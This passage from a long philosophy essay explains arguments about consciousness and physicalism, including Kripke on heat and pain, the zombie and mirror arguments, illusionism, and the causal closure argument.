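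Balog has a better reply. She accepts that C explains our knowledge only if we describe C in terms of experience, for instance by saying that a thought about pain contains a felt pain. She also accepts that the physical facts do not explain C when we describe it that way. If we describe C in neural terms, the physical facts do explain it, but it is no longer clear why C would give anyone knowledge of what pain is like. Balog argues that both descriptions could still refer to a single feature, just as "pain" and a neurological phrase could refer to a single state.

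If so, Chalmers has found a second explanatory gap rather than a non-physical feature. The strategy predicts this second gap, because describing C in terms of experience requires phenomenal concepts.

Chalmers would say this is circular, because physicalists use phenomenal concepts to explain away a puzzle about phenomenal concepts. Balog replies that his reasoning is circular too, since he has to assume that gaps of this kind reveal something non-physical, which the strategy denies. She calls the result a stalemate.

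Balog's reply shows that physicalists can accept both gaps without contradicting themselves. But it gives someone who doubts physicalism no reason to believe it, which is mainly what Chalmers set out to establish in his paper. He says explicitly that he isn't arguing there that physicalism is false. Balog thinks that only comparing the two theories as wholes could settle the matter, including how simple they are and how well they explain the mind's effects on the body.

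### Why Jackson changed his mind

The mind's effects persuaded Jackson to become a physicalist. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he points out that Mary's change from not knowing what red is like to knowing it has purely physical causes. Light enters her eyes and alters her brain. He thinks our opinions should not go beyond what we need to explain how we came to have them. Someone who believes a neighbour is at home because his lamp is on should reconsider on learning that a timer controls the lamp. Similarly, if physical events fully explain why Mary thinks she has discovered something new about the world, her belief is not evidence of anything non-physical.

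This is a reason to think the knowledge argument goes wrong, but it doesn't identify the mistake. Jackson thinks the mistake comes from how quickly experience gives us complicated information. A visitor to Chicago has to gather a lot of records to find out whether the weather is typical for the time of year. An experience of red also carries information about complicated relations, but it does so instantly, so we take the information to be about a simple quality. Since no simple physical quality fits, we conclude that the quality is non-physical.

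Jackson explains the idea further in Sobrado's interview *Conversation with Frank Jackson* (2025). In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal. The viewer's experience represents the lines as unequal, but nothing in the experience is itself unequal in length. Jackson thinks that our experience likewise represents a lemon as yellow, and that the yellow is not a quality of the experience.

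Jackson thinks colour experience represents a surface's place in a system of similarities ordered by hue, saturation and brightness, where pink, for instance, lies between red and white. Mary could calculate red's place in this system while she was in her room. After her release she recognises it directly, as we recognise a face without anyone telling us that we have met the person before. He thinks this closes the explanatory gap.

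His account explains the relations between colours better than it explains how each colour looks. Like functionalism, it has trouble with the inverted spectrum, since swapping perfectly symmetrical colour experiences would leave every similarity between them unchanged. Levine objects more generally that we can say what a state represents without saying what it is like to be in it.

Physicalists who reject Jackson's account of colour can still use his argument about causes. To answer it, dualists must say either that non-physical qualities affect the brain or that people can know about qualities that have no effect on what they believe.

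## Could a physical duplicate of a person lack consciousness?

The knowledge argument rests on what Mary can learn, while other arguments against physicalism rest on the claim that an exact physical duplicate of our world could lack experiences such as toothaches.

### Heat and pain

Early identity theorists often compared pain with heat. Scientists had discovered that heat is the motion of molecules, and they might discover that pain is the firing of C-fibres. According to *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015), identity theorists thought both statements were contingent, meaning that they were true but could have been false. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), lectures first published in 1972, Saul Kripke argued that neither could be contingent.

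Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals, but he might not have. "The inventor of bifocals" would then have described someone else or nobody. But the name "Benjamin Franklin" refers to the same man in every situation we imagine, including those in which he invents nothing. Kripke called such an expression a rigid designator. If two rigid designators refer to the same thing, the statement that one is the other could not have been false, because nothing can exist without itself. People may still need research to discover that it is true, as they did with water and H2O. But if water is H2O, there could never have been water without H2O.

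Kripke thought that "pain" and "C-fibre firing" are both rigid designators. If so, identity theorists can't concede that the firing might have occurred without pain. Many did, because they thought a brain state is a pain only if it plays a certain causal role, which it might not have played. Kripke replied that, on this view, the very pain you feel now could have existed without being a pain, or even a mental state, which he found absurd. Realiser functionalists can accept this, just as they accept that the winning lottery number could have lost. But it is harder to believe about a pain, which seems to be a pain because of how it feels.

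Identity theorists therefore have to explain why it seems that pain and C-fibre firing could each occur without the other if they can't. Kripke showed how to do this for heat. People originally picked out heat as whatever causes a certain sensation. Molecules could have moved without causing that sensation in anyone. Something else could have caused it instead, and creatures might then have called that other cause "heat". So when we seem to imagine heat without molecular motion, we are imagining the sensation of heat without molecular motion, which really is possible, and describing it wrongly.

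The same explanation for pain would be that C-fibres could have fired without causing the feeling of pain. The identity theorist has to deny this, because the feeling of pain is pain. A person who feels exactly as if she were in pain is in pain, whereas a fire can be hot when nobody feels it, and a person can feel hot when there is no heat.

Kripke also imagined God creating the world. To create heat, God only had to set molecules moving, and making creatures who could feel the heat was a further task. If pain is C-fibre firing, then to create pain God only had to make C-fibres fire. But it seems that God would also have had to make the creatures feel the firing as pain, because they might have felt it as a tickle, as warmth, or not at all.

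Kripke admitted that identity theorists might find another explanation, though he thought these points counted heavily against the usual forms of materialism. Polák (2022), in *Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument*, objects that Kripke doesn't rigorously distinguish the meanings of the terms in these identities. Most physicalists accept Kripke's contrast between heat and pain but try to explain it differently, usually by appealing to the special nature of phenomenal concepts. In *Materialism and Qualia*, Joseph Levine instead turned Kripke's argument into one about what we can know, which became the explanatory gap argument.

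### The zombie argument

In 1931 the philosopher G. F. Stout, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, attacked epiphenomenalism, the view that experiences have no effects, by describing a world of zombies, physically just like ours but without experience. If epiphenomenalism were true, he argued, human bodies would have built bridges, spoken in Parliament and argued about materialism even if nobody had ever felt anything. He thought this was incredible to common sense. In 1974 Robert Kirk used zombies to argue against physicalism, and David Chalmers developed the argument most fully.

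Hardly anyone thinks that zombies exist. What matters is whether they could have existed if the laws of nature had been different.

Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, uses P for all the truths of microphysics and Q for some truth about experience, such as that somebody is conscious. In its simplest form, the argument is:

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
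2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.
4. Therefore physicalism is false.

The argument against physicalism requires only that one person's physical duplicate could, for one moment, see a slightly different shade in the background than the person does, not that there could be a whole world of zombies. Objections that apply only to zombies therefore don't refute this version of the argument.

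Chalmers calls something "conceivable" if even a perfect reasoner could not rule it out by reasoning alone. Flying pigs are conceivable. It is not conceivable that pi is an exact fraction, because mathematicians can prove that it isn't, though someone who has never seen the proof may think it could be.

Water seems to be a counterexample to the second premise. Nobody could work out by reasoning alone that water is H2O, so it is conceivable that it isn't. But if Kripke is right, it is impossible for water not to be H2O.

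### Two ways to think about an imagined world

Chalmers answers with a theory called two-dimensional semantics. We can imagine a world where the clear liquid in the rivers and lakes is another chemical, XYZ, instead of H2O. There are two ways to ask what "water" refers to in that world.

We might suppose that our own world has turned out to be like this, which philosophers call considering the world as actual. If chemists announced that they had made a mistake and that the liquid we have been drinking all our lives is XYZ, we would say that water is XYZ.

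Or we might take it as settled that our water is H2O, and treat the XYZ world only as a way things could have been. We would then say that the XYZ world has no water, only a liquid that resembles it. Philosophers call this considering the world as counterfactual.

| Imagined world | Considered as actual | Considered as counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| The liquid in the rivers is XYZ, and there is no H2O | "Water" picks out XYZ | "Water" picks out nothing |
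| People have a state that feels like pain, but they have no C-fibres | "Pain" picks out that state | "Pain" picks out that state |

The answers differ for "water" because something can look and taste like water without being water. According to Chalmers, they are the same for "pain" because anything that feels like pain is pain.

He can then restate the link between conceivability and possibility. If a statement is conceivable, it is true of some possible world considered as actual. "Water is not H2O" fits this rule because the XYZ world is possible and the statement is true of that world considered as actual. By the same rule, some possible world considered as actual has our physics and no consciousness. Since "conscious" picks out the same thing when we consider that world as counterfactual, its inhabitants really would have lacked consciousness.

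Chalmers himself points out a gap in this argument. Words like "mass" may work like "water". If "mass" refers to whatever makes things resist acceleration in our world, something else might make them resist it in the zombie world. Our own kind of mass might then guarantee consciousness because of some inner nature that physics doesn't describe. Chalmers therefore concludes only that either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

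Philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong, if it does. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 16.4% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that zombies are inconceivable, 36.5% that they are conceivable but not possible, and 24.4% that they are possible, while 22.5% gave some other answer (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*).

### Are zombies conceivable?

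If David Lewis was right to define pain by its causal role, zombies are inconceivable, because their states would have the same causes and effects as ours and so would include pain. But Chalmers notes that most philosophers reject such definitions.

Daniel Dennett objects to the zombie argument much as he did to the Mary argument, saying that people who claim to conceive of zombies haven't imagined them thoroughly enough. A zombie has to remember what it saw, compare it with what it sees now and discuss the difference as intelligently as we would. Dennett thinks consciousness is just a huge collection of such abilities, so anyone who imagined them all would have imagined a conscious person. This will persuade functionalists, but others can imagine all the abilities and still ask whether the creature feels anything.

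To argue that zombies are conceivable, Chalmers returns to the tiny people who take over the work of your neurons. He thinks the crowd would be conscious, but argues that we can conceive of it lacking consciousness. If that involves no contradiction, it is hard to see how replacing the tiny people with neurons could introduce one.

Kirk now thinks the idea of zombies is incoherent, a change of mind that Sepetyi discusses in *Robert Kirk's Attempted Intellectual Filicide*. Kirk argues that if zombies are conceivable, then so is a world like ours in which experiences have no effects. But attending to experiences, comparing them and remembering them are all causal processes, so if experiences had no effects, we could not be in touch with them as we obviously are. Chalmers replies that we don't need to be affected by an experience to know it, because simply having it acquaints us with it. He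 also points out that many philosophers who think experiences have effects find zombies conceivable.

Daniel Stoljar objects that we don't know all the physical facts, so when we try to conceive of a physical duplicate we may leave out whatever makes people conscious. Chalmers thinks this objection succeeds only if the missing facts concern the inner nature of matter. In his view, if we learned more about how matter is arranged and how it moves, we could still conceive just as easily of a physical duplicate that lacks consciousness.

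No one has found a contradiction in the description of a zombie without assuming a disputed theory of consciousness. This is a reason to think zombies are conceivable, but a fairly weak one, since contradictions can be hard to find.

### Conceivable but impossible

The most common view in the survey was that zombies are conceivable but impossible. Physicalists who hold this view think pain is a physical state, so a world with that state and no pain is as impossible as water without H2O.

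Chalmers replies that the two cases differ. When we conceive that water isn't H2O, we have a possible world in mind but describe it wrongly. The physicalist has to say that when we conceive of zombies, we have no possible world in mind. The statement that P guarantees Q would then be what Chalmers calls a "strong necessity". Nobody could establish it by reasoning alone, yet it would be true of every possible world, even when that world is considered as actual. He thinks there are no strong necessities.

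A godless universe may be an example of something conceivable but impossible. Some theists believe that God exists in every possible world, but that nobody could prove this by reasoning alone. Chalmers rejects this view, and adds that it would not help physicalists even if it were true. The physical facts could not then exist without God, but God would still not be physical. Similarly, brain states might necessitate pains without being pains.

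Chalmers thinks mathematics may provide harder cases, if there are mathematical truths that nobody could know. He replies that a truth that is unprovable in one formal system may still be knowable in some other way. Even if a perfect reasoner could not rule out the opposite of such a truth, nobody can clearly imagine a situation in which that opposite holds, as we seem able to imagine zombies.

Some physicalists try to explain why consciousness might be the one exception to Chalmers's rule. Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin, like Nagel, suggest that experiences and brain states seem separable because we think about them in different ways. Chalmers answers that we also use different processes to think about colours and shapes, but nobody concludes that red squares are impossible.

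This reply shows that the psychological explanation isn't evidence that zombies are impossible, but physicalists don't need it to be. They can argue that pain is a brain state because this is the simplest explanation of the evidence, and use the psychology only to explain why zombies still seem possible. Any independent evidence that pain is a brain state is also evidence against Chalmers's rule, so the zombie argument adds little for someone who already finds that evidence convincing.

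Katalin Balog noticed that zombie philosophers would make the zombie argument too. Physicalism is true in their world, so their argument must be unsound, and she thinks ours must be unsound for the same reason. Chalmers answers that the argument assumes somebody is conscious, which is true when we say it but false when a zombie does. His answer depends on what a zombie means by "conscious". If the word refers to whatever brain state leads zombies to use it, what they say is true, and Balog's objection stands.

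### The mirror argument

Keith Frankish and others have turned the zombie argument against dualism. An anti-zombie, as Frankish calls it, is a physical duplicate of a person that is conscious because of the physical facts alone. This also seems conceivable, since many philosophers believe that we are such creatures ourselves. The argument then runs:

1. It is conceivable that physical facts exactly like ours make people conscious by themselves.
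2. Whatever is conceivable is possible.
3. So in some possible world, those physical facts make people conscious by themselves.
4. If they do so in one possible world, they do so in every possible world where they hold.
5. Therefore zombies are impossible.

The fourth step follows from the words "by themselves". If the physical facts are enough for consciousness, no other difference between two worlds, such as a difference in psychophysical laws, could remove it.

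Both arguments use the same rule, so either the rule is false or one of the two creatures isn't really conceivable. Several philosophers conclude that the rule is false. Richard Brown, who calls anti-zombies "shombies", is willing to accept the rule, but he says in *The Conceivability of Shombies* that the zombie argument is still inconclusive. He has argued elsewhere that if shombies are conceivable, zombies are not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Campbell, Copeland and Deng (2017) argue that every conceivability argument has an equally good mirror image.

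Chalmers denies that anti-zombies are conceivable. To conceive of a zombie world, we only have to imagine what it contains. That isn't enough for an anti-zombie world, because it could contain the same physical things and experiences that a dualist thinks our world contains. We also have to conceive that its physical facts are enough for consciousness, which means that no possible world has those facts without consciousness. Chalmers accepts that we can't rule this out at first glance, but he thinks an ideal reasoner could.

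The two arguments do differ in this way, but Chalmers's confidence about the ideal reasoner comes partly from his view that reasoning alone can establish the link between conceivability and possibility, a view physicalists reject. The mirror argument gives dualists little reason to become physicalists, but it shows how much the zombie argument depends on that link.

### Illusionism

The zombie argument also assumes that Q is true, and that people really are phenomenally conscious. Illusionists reject this assumption. Frankish (2016) explains their view in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* by asking what scientists should do if someone seemed to move objects by thought. They could look for new psychic forces, try to explain the ability by known forces such as electromagnetism, or look for the trick. Frankish says that dualists respond to consciousness in the first way and most physicalists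 in the second, while he responds in the third.

On Frankish's view, experiences have only physical properties. When we attend to our experiences, we are aware of some of these properties but misrepresent them as simple felt qualities. He calls these misrepresented properties "quasi-phenomenal". The quasi-phenomenal property of a toothache is not itself painful, but it reliably makes us judge that the toothache has a painful feel.

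Dennett compared consciousness to the icons on a computer screen. Dragging a file into a folder is a useful way to control a computer, but nothing inside the machine looks like a file or a folder. Nicholas Humphrey prefers to compare consciousness to an object built by the psychologist Richard Gregory. The object is an ungainly structure from most angles, but from one angle it looks like a solid triangle that could not exist in three dimensions. Humphrey thinks a brain state can likewise seem to have impossible properties when we are aware of it from the inside.

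People used to call this view eliminativism about phenomenal consciousness, but Frankish avoids the name because it suggests that we have merely adopted a bad theory and that beliefs and desires should be rejected too. He thinks the illusion may be built into us, in which case learning about it would not dispel it. He accepts that people see colours and suffer toothaches but denies that these states have phenomenal properties. Closer to Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism* describes him as believing that consciousness is real but not what it seems.

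Frankish accepts that we are zombies in the technical sense, if phenomenal properties are all that zombies lack. But he rejects the usual description of a zombie as dark inside. A zombie would be aware of its own states in the same way we are, and he thinks an inner life consists only of this awareness.

### The meta-problem

Illusionists have to explain why people are so convinced that experiences have phenomenal properties, and other theorists face a similar question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the "meta-problem of consciousness", which Chalmers discussed in 2018, as the problem of explaining why dualism seems true, whether or not it is. This should be easier than the hard problem. When a woman says that no brain process could be the same thing as her pain, her words are physical events, and neuroscientists could in principle find their causes.

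Illusionists answer that we notice our sensory states without noticing how they work. Seeing a red tomato involves complicated chemistry, information about the tomato, and effects on mood and attention, but we are aware of all this as one simple quality. Georges Rey compares us to a child in a dark cinema who thinks the cartoon characters are real because the separate frames go by too fast to see.

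Frankish thinks solving the meta-problem would leave nothing else to explain. Like Jackson, he discounts a belief in something if we can fully explain the belief without appealing to that thing. He adds that such an explanation is a reason to regard the thing, such as a UFO, as an illusion. Chalmers acknowledges that the corresponding argument against non-physical experiences has force, because he accepts that people would say the same things about consciousness without them.

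But some explanations of a belief include the thing believed in. People believe in the Moon because they see it, so explaining their belief doesn't cast doubt on the Moon. An identity theorist can likewise say that pains are brain states that cause people to believe in them. Frankish's argument therefore casts doubt on experiences that play no part in causing our beliefs about them, but not on pains as the identity theorist understands them.

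It is also unclear how many people have the intuition that illusionists want to explain. Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, doubts that people in general are under any such illusion, and notes that "qualia" and "phenomenal property" are technical terms that philosophers define in terms of each other. His doubt has some support from the survey that found laypeople had mixed opinions about whether consciousness is physical.

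### Is the seeming itself an experience?

Many people think illusionism refutes itself, because if it seems to you that your tooth hurts, then it hurts. An object can look like an impossible triangle without being one, but John Searle argues that with consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality". Kripke's contrast between heat and pain rests on the same idea.

Frankish replies that "seems" has two meanings here. It can mean that you have an experience that feels just like a toothache, in which case you do have the experience. It can also mean that your brain represents you as having a state with a painful feel. A brain can represent something that doesn't exist, as a map can show an island that was never there. Frankish uses only the second meaning, so he doesn't explain one felt quality by assuming another.

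This answers the charge that illusionism contradicts itself. But someone with a toothache will probably say that they don't just represent pain, and that the tooth also hurts. Chalmers holds that this hurting is part of the data any theory has to explain, and that we are directly acquainted with it. Frankish replies in *Not Disillusioned* (2016) that treating phenomenal properties as data assumes that they exist, which is the point in dispute. He also argues that acquaintance with a feeling could not make our reports of it certain, because we must represent the feeling to think or talk about it, and representations can be wrong.

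Frankish is right that people can be wrong about their experiences. They overestimate how much detail they see, for example. But these mistakes are about what an experience is like, and concluding that no experience has any felt quality is a much larger step. We also have no independent way to check whether experiences have felt qualities. Frankish takes this to mean that we could be wrong to think they do, but it makes it equally hard to show that we are. His case therefore rests mainly on the difficulty of fitting phenomenal properties into physics, and many people will be more certain that toothaches hurt than that physicalism is true.

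A physicalist might hold that felt qualities exist but are not private, indescribable or non-physical. Frankish thinks this middle position is unstable, because he can't see what is left of a felt quality without these features. Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, agrees that physicalists have to be illusionists, though he rejects physicalism.

In *New essay in draft* (2016), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposes to define phenomenal consciousness by examples. Sights, sounds, vivid emotions and dreams have it, and the release of growth hormone does not. The definition doesn't require consciousness to be non-physical or our beliefs about it to be infallible, so physicalists can accept that it exists. An identity theorist can then say that what all the positive examples share is some type of brain activity. The identity theorist doesn't have to deny that toothaches hurt,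 but still hasn't explained why that activity hurts. Frankish would rather explain an illusion than accept a reality that nobody can explain, although he admits that illusionists don't yet have a detailed explanation either.

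## How could a non-physical property affect behaviour?

A cook rests her hand on a stove she thinks is off. The metal slowly heats up, her palm starts to hurt, and she lifts her hand. She would say she moved it because it hurt. But if the feeling of pain is a non-physical property, as supporters of the zombie argument believe, it is hard to see how it could make her hand move.

It matters that the stove heats up slowly, because when people touch something very hot, the first jerk of the arm is a reflex that runs through the spinal cord. Morrison, Perini and Dunham (2013) point out in *Facets and mechanisms of adaptive pain behavior* that withdrawal reflexes occur even in anaesthetised animals, so they are poor examples of pain causing movement. Gradual heating leaves more time for a decision. Plaghki, Decruynaere and colleagues (2010) found in *The Fine Tuning of Pain Thresholds* that the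 nerve fibres that respond to gradual heating carry signals at only about 0.8 metres per second. A signal therefore takes roughly a second to travel up the cook's arm, and her brain then needs time to process it and send a command to her muscles.

### The causal argument

The best-known argument for physicalism starts from cases like this. In David Papineau's version, it runs roughly as follows:

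1. Conscious states have physical effects. The cook's pain makes her hand move.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. Activity in the cook's nerves and brain is enough to make her hand move.
3. The physical effects of conscious states do not regularly have two independent causes, each sufficient by itself.
4. Therefore conscious states are not something separate from their physical causes. The cook's pain is physical.

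The second premise is the principle of causal closure. Papineau (2005), in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, states it more exactly: every physical effect has a sufficient immediate physical cause, if it has a sufficient immediate cause at all. "Sufficient" means that the brain activity can produce the effect without anything non-physical. "Immediate" means that it does so without a non-physical intermediary. The final clause allows for quantum events that have no sufficient cause. Papineau holds that physical causes still fix the probabilities of those events.

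Closure is compatible with a ghost that never affects anything physical, so it does not imply that everything is physical. It also doesn't hold in every science. Biology, for example, is not closed, because some biological effects have causes outside biology, such as the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Closure doesn't require a finished physics if "physical" just means "not fundamentally mental".

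### The evidence for closure

Whether closure is true is a scientific question, and scientists' views on it have changed several times. Descartes thought the world's total quantity of motion never changes, and he measured it by multiplying each body's size by its speed. A car that rounds a bend at a steady speed keeps the same quantity of motion. A mind could therefore steer particles in the brain without breaking Descartes's law, as long as it didn't change their speed.

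Leibniz realised that momentum, which depends on direction as well as speed, also stays constant when bodies collide. He thought that bodies change their motion only through collisions, so the mind could not affect how they move. He concluded that mind and body never affect each other, not that the mind is physical. He thought God had arranged for the two to stay coordinated.

Newton's physics allowed the mind to affect the body again. Forces such as gravity could change an object's motion without a collision, and Newton's followers set no limit on the number of kinds of force. Many of them believed that living bodies and minds had special forces. In the mid-19th century, physicists concluded that all forces conserve the total of kinetic energy (the energy of motion) and potential energy (stored energy). A mental force could still exist if it stored any energy it took and later gave it back,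 and the phrase "nervous energy" comes from this idea. But such a force would have to follow strict laws and could not arise spontaneously.

Papineau thinks the most important evidence came later, from physiology and molecular biology. During the 20th century, researchers learned a great deal about how nerve cells work and found no sign of forces other than those that also act outside living bodies. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) notes, philosophers began publishing arguments for physicalism in the 1950s, when belief in mental forces had become a minority view. The arguments of J. J. C. Smart and David Lewis both depend on closure. If a non-physical pain could lift the cook's hand, it would help to explain her behaviour, so it would not be one of Smart's "danglers", and Lewis could not assume that a physical state fills the role of pain.

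This evidence is good but indirect. Nobody has followed every step from a burned palm to a lifted hand in a living person and checked that nothing else contributed. But physiologists have shown that the parts of the system, such as the channels that let charged particles into a neuron, work by ordinary chemistry wherever anyone has examined them. A defender of mental forces has to suppose that these forces act only where nobody has looked closely enough, or are too weak for anyone to have noticed.

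### Conservation of energy

Critics of dualism often use a quicker argument, based on the conservation laws of physics. If a non-physical pain moved the cook's hand, it would change the energy or momentum of particles in her brain, which would break those laws. Daniel Dennett wrote that many people regard this as dualism's "inescapable and fatal flaw". The objection applies to property dualists who think felt qualities affect the brain, as well as to believers in souls.

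In *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind*, Pitts (2019) replies that the objection assumes what it is supposed to prove. Conservation laws apply separately to every region of space, and the energy in a region changes only by the amount that flows across its boundary. In *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, Cucu and Pitts (2019) compare this to the number of people in a room, which changes only when someone enters or leaves, provided nobody is born or dies there.

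The laws are also conditional. The mathematician Emmy Noether showed in 1918 that conservation laws follow from symmetries, and the conservation of energy follows from the fact that the laws of physics work in the same way at all times. For a simple system of particles,

dE/dt = −∂L/∂t.

Here E is the total energy, t is time, and L is the Lagrangian, a function from which physicists work out how the particles move. The left side is the rate at which the energy changes. The right side is zero unless L changes with time for some reason other than the particles' own movement. If nothing outside the system acts on the particles, L doesn't change in this way, so the energy stays constant. But if a non-physical pain pushed on the particles at noon and stopped a minute later, L would change in this way, and the equation would no longer imply that the energy stays constant.

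An interactionist, who thinks that mind and body affect each other, can therefore accept these laws. They should expect energy to stay constant in stars and refrigerators, but not in a brain while a mind is acting on it. A critic who insists that energy must also stay constant in the brain has already assumed that nothing non-physical acts there.

Other replies to the objection are weaker. Some dualists say that the mind only moves energy from one part of the brain to another. But unless the energy crossed the space between, this would still violate local conservation of energy. Robin Collins argues in *Modern Physics and the Energy Conservation Objection to Mind-Body Dualism* that conservation of energy already fails in general relativity, so dualism has no such law to violate. Pitts thinks that general relativity actually makes interaction harder. In the simplest case he considers, the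 theory allows a non-physical influence only if it is the same at every place and time, and such an influence could not lift one particular hand. He admits that more complicated cases might turn out differently.

Pitts doesn't claim to have vindicated dualism. He thinks a fair objection to it must come from studying the brain, and that most experts would say such objections exist. One of his examples is a 1999 paper in which David Wilson estimated that the smallest disturbance that could make a neuron fire, for instance by opening its sodium channels, is significantly larger than quantum uncertainty allows. If Wilson is right, a non-physical mind could not influence behaviour without breaking physical laws.

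### Looking for the mind's effects in the brain

In *Turning the Tables*, Alin Cucu (2023) argues that neuroscience supports dualism. He considers actions that people start without any outside cue, such as raising a finger when they feel like it. The activity behind such an action seems to begin in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and then to spread through the frontal lobes to the spinal cord and the muscles. Cucu asks what makes the first neurons in this sequence fire faster, and he finds no plausible physical answer. Hormones generally act too slowly. Water molecules occasionally move fast enough to force open a channel in a neuron, but probably not often enough. Pacemaker cells can fire without any input, but as far as he knows they exist only in the heart. He concludes that energy is probably not conserved in these first neurons, and that a non-physical mind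 is the most obvious explanation.

Cucu is wrong about pacemaker cells. Cucu's sequence starts in the basal ganglia, and *Cellular and Synaptic Dysfunctions in Parkinson's Disease* describes neurons in several parts of that region that fire continuously with no excitatory input. According to *Calcium, Bioenergetics, and Parkinson's Disease*, the dopamine neurons of the substantia nigra, another part of the basal ganglia, fire one to four times a second on their own, and signals from other neurons speed them up or slow them down.

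Pacemaking alone does not explain why neurons speed up just before an action. But in a network that is always active, small fluctuations might add up until they trigger a movement. Cucu mentions a proposal of this kind and replies that the mind might be causing the fluctuations. He has no direct evidence that it does, and nobody has measured unexplained energy in these neurons. He admits that he knows of no research on this question and that future researchers may find a physical cause.

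Cucu's argument doesn't apply to the cook. He excludes responses to outside stimuli because he accepts that an unbroken physical chain could run from the stimulus through the brain to the muscles. If such a chain runs from her palm to her arm, a non-physical pain contributes nothing to the arm's movement, even if Cucu is right about spontaneous actions.

Other dualists, such as John Eccles, have appealed to quantum mechanics. If physical laws leave some events in neurons to chance, perhaps the mind can influence those events without breaking any law. But quantum laws fix the probability of each outcome. Suppose the physical state of the cook's brain gives her hand a 50% chance of moving in the next second. If her pain raises that chance to 90%, physical causes did not fix the probability, so closure is false. If the chance stays at 50%, the pain seems to have made no difference. Some physicists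 and philosophers think instead that conscious observation makes a quantum system settle into a definite state, but this interpretation is disputed.

In the 17th century, Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how a mind and a body could interact when they are so different. Her objection is weak unless all causes work by pushing, as billiard balls do. The main problem with interactionism is that it predicts an effect nobody has found. Somewhere between the cook's palm and her muscles, some neuron must behave in a way we would not expect from physics alone. Clear evidence that thought can move matter would support interactionism, but the Freedman group's experiment with an arrow on a screen did not provide it.

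### Two causes for one movement

A dualist who accepts closure can still say that the cook's pain moved her hand, if the movement had two sufficient causes. Events sometimes do. In Papineau's example, a man is shot and struck by lightning at the same moment, when either would have killed him. Such coincidences are rare, but every movement due to a pain would have two causes, and Papineau thinks dualists have no plausible mechanism to explain why the two always occur together.

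Property dualists can explain why pain always accompanies a certain brain state by proposing a psychophysical law that guarantees it. It is harder for them to explain what the pain contributes. If the physical world is causally closed, the same brain activity would still have lifted the hand without the pain.

Eugene Mills, who defends the idea of double causes, replies that a sufficient cause need not explain every feature of its effect. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a rock is enough to break a window, but it doesn't explain why this is the third window to break in the house that year. The earlier breakages explain that. This is true, but being the third depends on how one breakage relates to others. We wanted the cook's pain to explain why her hand moved at all, and the brain activity already explains that.

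### Lowe's hidden link

E. J. Lowe suggested that the brain state causes the pain, and the pain causes whatever physical event we would have expected the brain state to cause directly. Because the pain occurs at the same time as the brain state, a physiologist tracing the sequence from brain state to movement would see no gap.

This conflicts with the form of closure given above, which requires an immediate physical cause. But in *Causal closure principles and emergentism*, Lowe points out that Papineau has also used a version which requires only that all physical effects have sufficient physical causes. Lowe's sequence satisfies that version, because the brain state is sufficient to produce the pain and the pain is sufficient to produce the movement. No observation of neurons could distinguish his theory from one in which the brain state moves the hand directly.

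Critics object that it would be an absurd coincidence if every pain had exactly the effect that its brain state would otherwise have had. Lowe doubted that it makes sense to call a basic law a coincidence. Ralph Weir objects more convincingly that the theory complicates the causal story without explaining anything more. If a brain state can cause a pain, it is simpler to suppose that the brain state also causes the movement and that the pain does nothing.

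### Epiphenomenalism

Epiphenomenalists accept that conclusion. They think activity in the cook's brain causes both her pain and the movement of her hand. The biologist Thomas Huxley made the view well known in the 19th century, drawing partly on his observations of reflexes in frogs. Epiphenomenalism is fully consistent with closure, but it implies that the pain played no part in her lifting her hand, which most people find very hard to believe.

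William James objected that if conscious states do nothing, there seems to be no reason for them to have evolved. Pain, for example, looks useful. Plaghki and colleagues note that people born unable to feel pain constantly suffer burns, wounds and fractures, and die young unless others protect them. An epiphenomenalist can answer that these people also lack the nerve signals that lead other people to protect themselves, so their injuries don't show that the feeling itself is useful.

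Frank Jackson gave a more general reply when he was a dualist. Evolution produces many useless or harmful by-products. For example, polar bears evolved thick coats for warmth, but the coats are also heavy. Jackson thought pain could likewise be a by-product of a useful brain state.

The comparison fails because the physical facts that make a thick coat warm also make it heavy. According to dualists, no physical fact implies that a brain state that moves a hand must also hurt, and only an additional psychophysical law connects that state to pain. Evolution can explain why the cook has the brain state, but not why that law exists.

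Epiphenomenalism also makes it puzzling how people can talk about their experiences. If it is true, then when the cook says "that hurt", physical events cause her words, and the pain plays no part. She would have said the same thing even if she had felt nothing. Her memory of the pain the next day also comes from the brain activity rather than the pain itself. Ole Koksvik argues in *In Defence of Interactionism* that, on this view, our experiences make no difference to whether our judgements about them are justified, which he finds incredible.

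An epiphenomenalist can reply that the cook's words are still reliable, because one brain state causes both the pain and the report. A falling barometer can likewise be a reliable sign of a storm that didn't cause it to fall, because low air pressure causes both. But we trust barometers because people have compared their readings with the weather. Nobody can compare reports of pain with pains without relying on more reports or memories. David Chalmers's idea that simply having an experience acquaints us with it might explain how the cook knows she is in pain now, but the pain would still play no part in causing what she says about it.

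Epiphenomenalism also makes it harder to justify the belief that other people have minds. The cook may reason that her own pain makes her pull away from stoves, so pain probably explains why others do the same. An epiphenomenalist can't use this argument, because they don't think pain explains anyone's behaviour. They can only infer from their own case that people with similar brains probably have similar experiences.

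### Kim's exclusion argument

The causal argument can also be a problem for non-reductive physicalists, who deny that pain is identical with any type of neural activity. Jaegwon Kim, who later became a dualist about felt qualities alone, argued that these physicalists have the same problem as dualists.

Suppose that neural activity N underlies the cook's pain and is enough to make her hand move. If being in pain is a different property from having N, then either the movement has two causes or her pain did not cause it. Kim thought that a mental property can have physical effects only if it is identical with a physical property.

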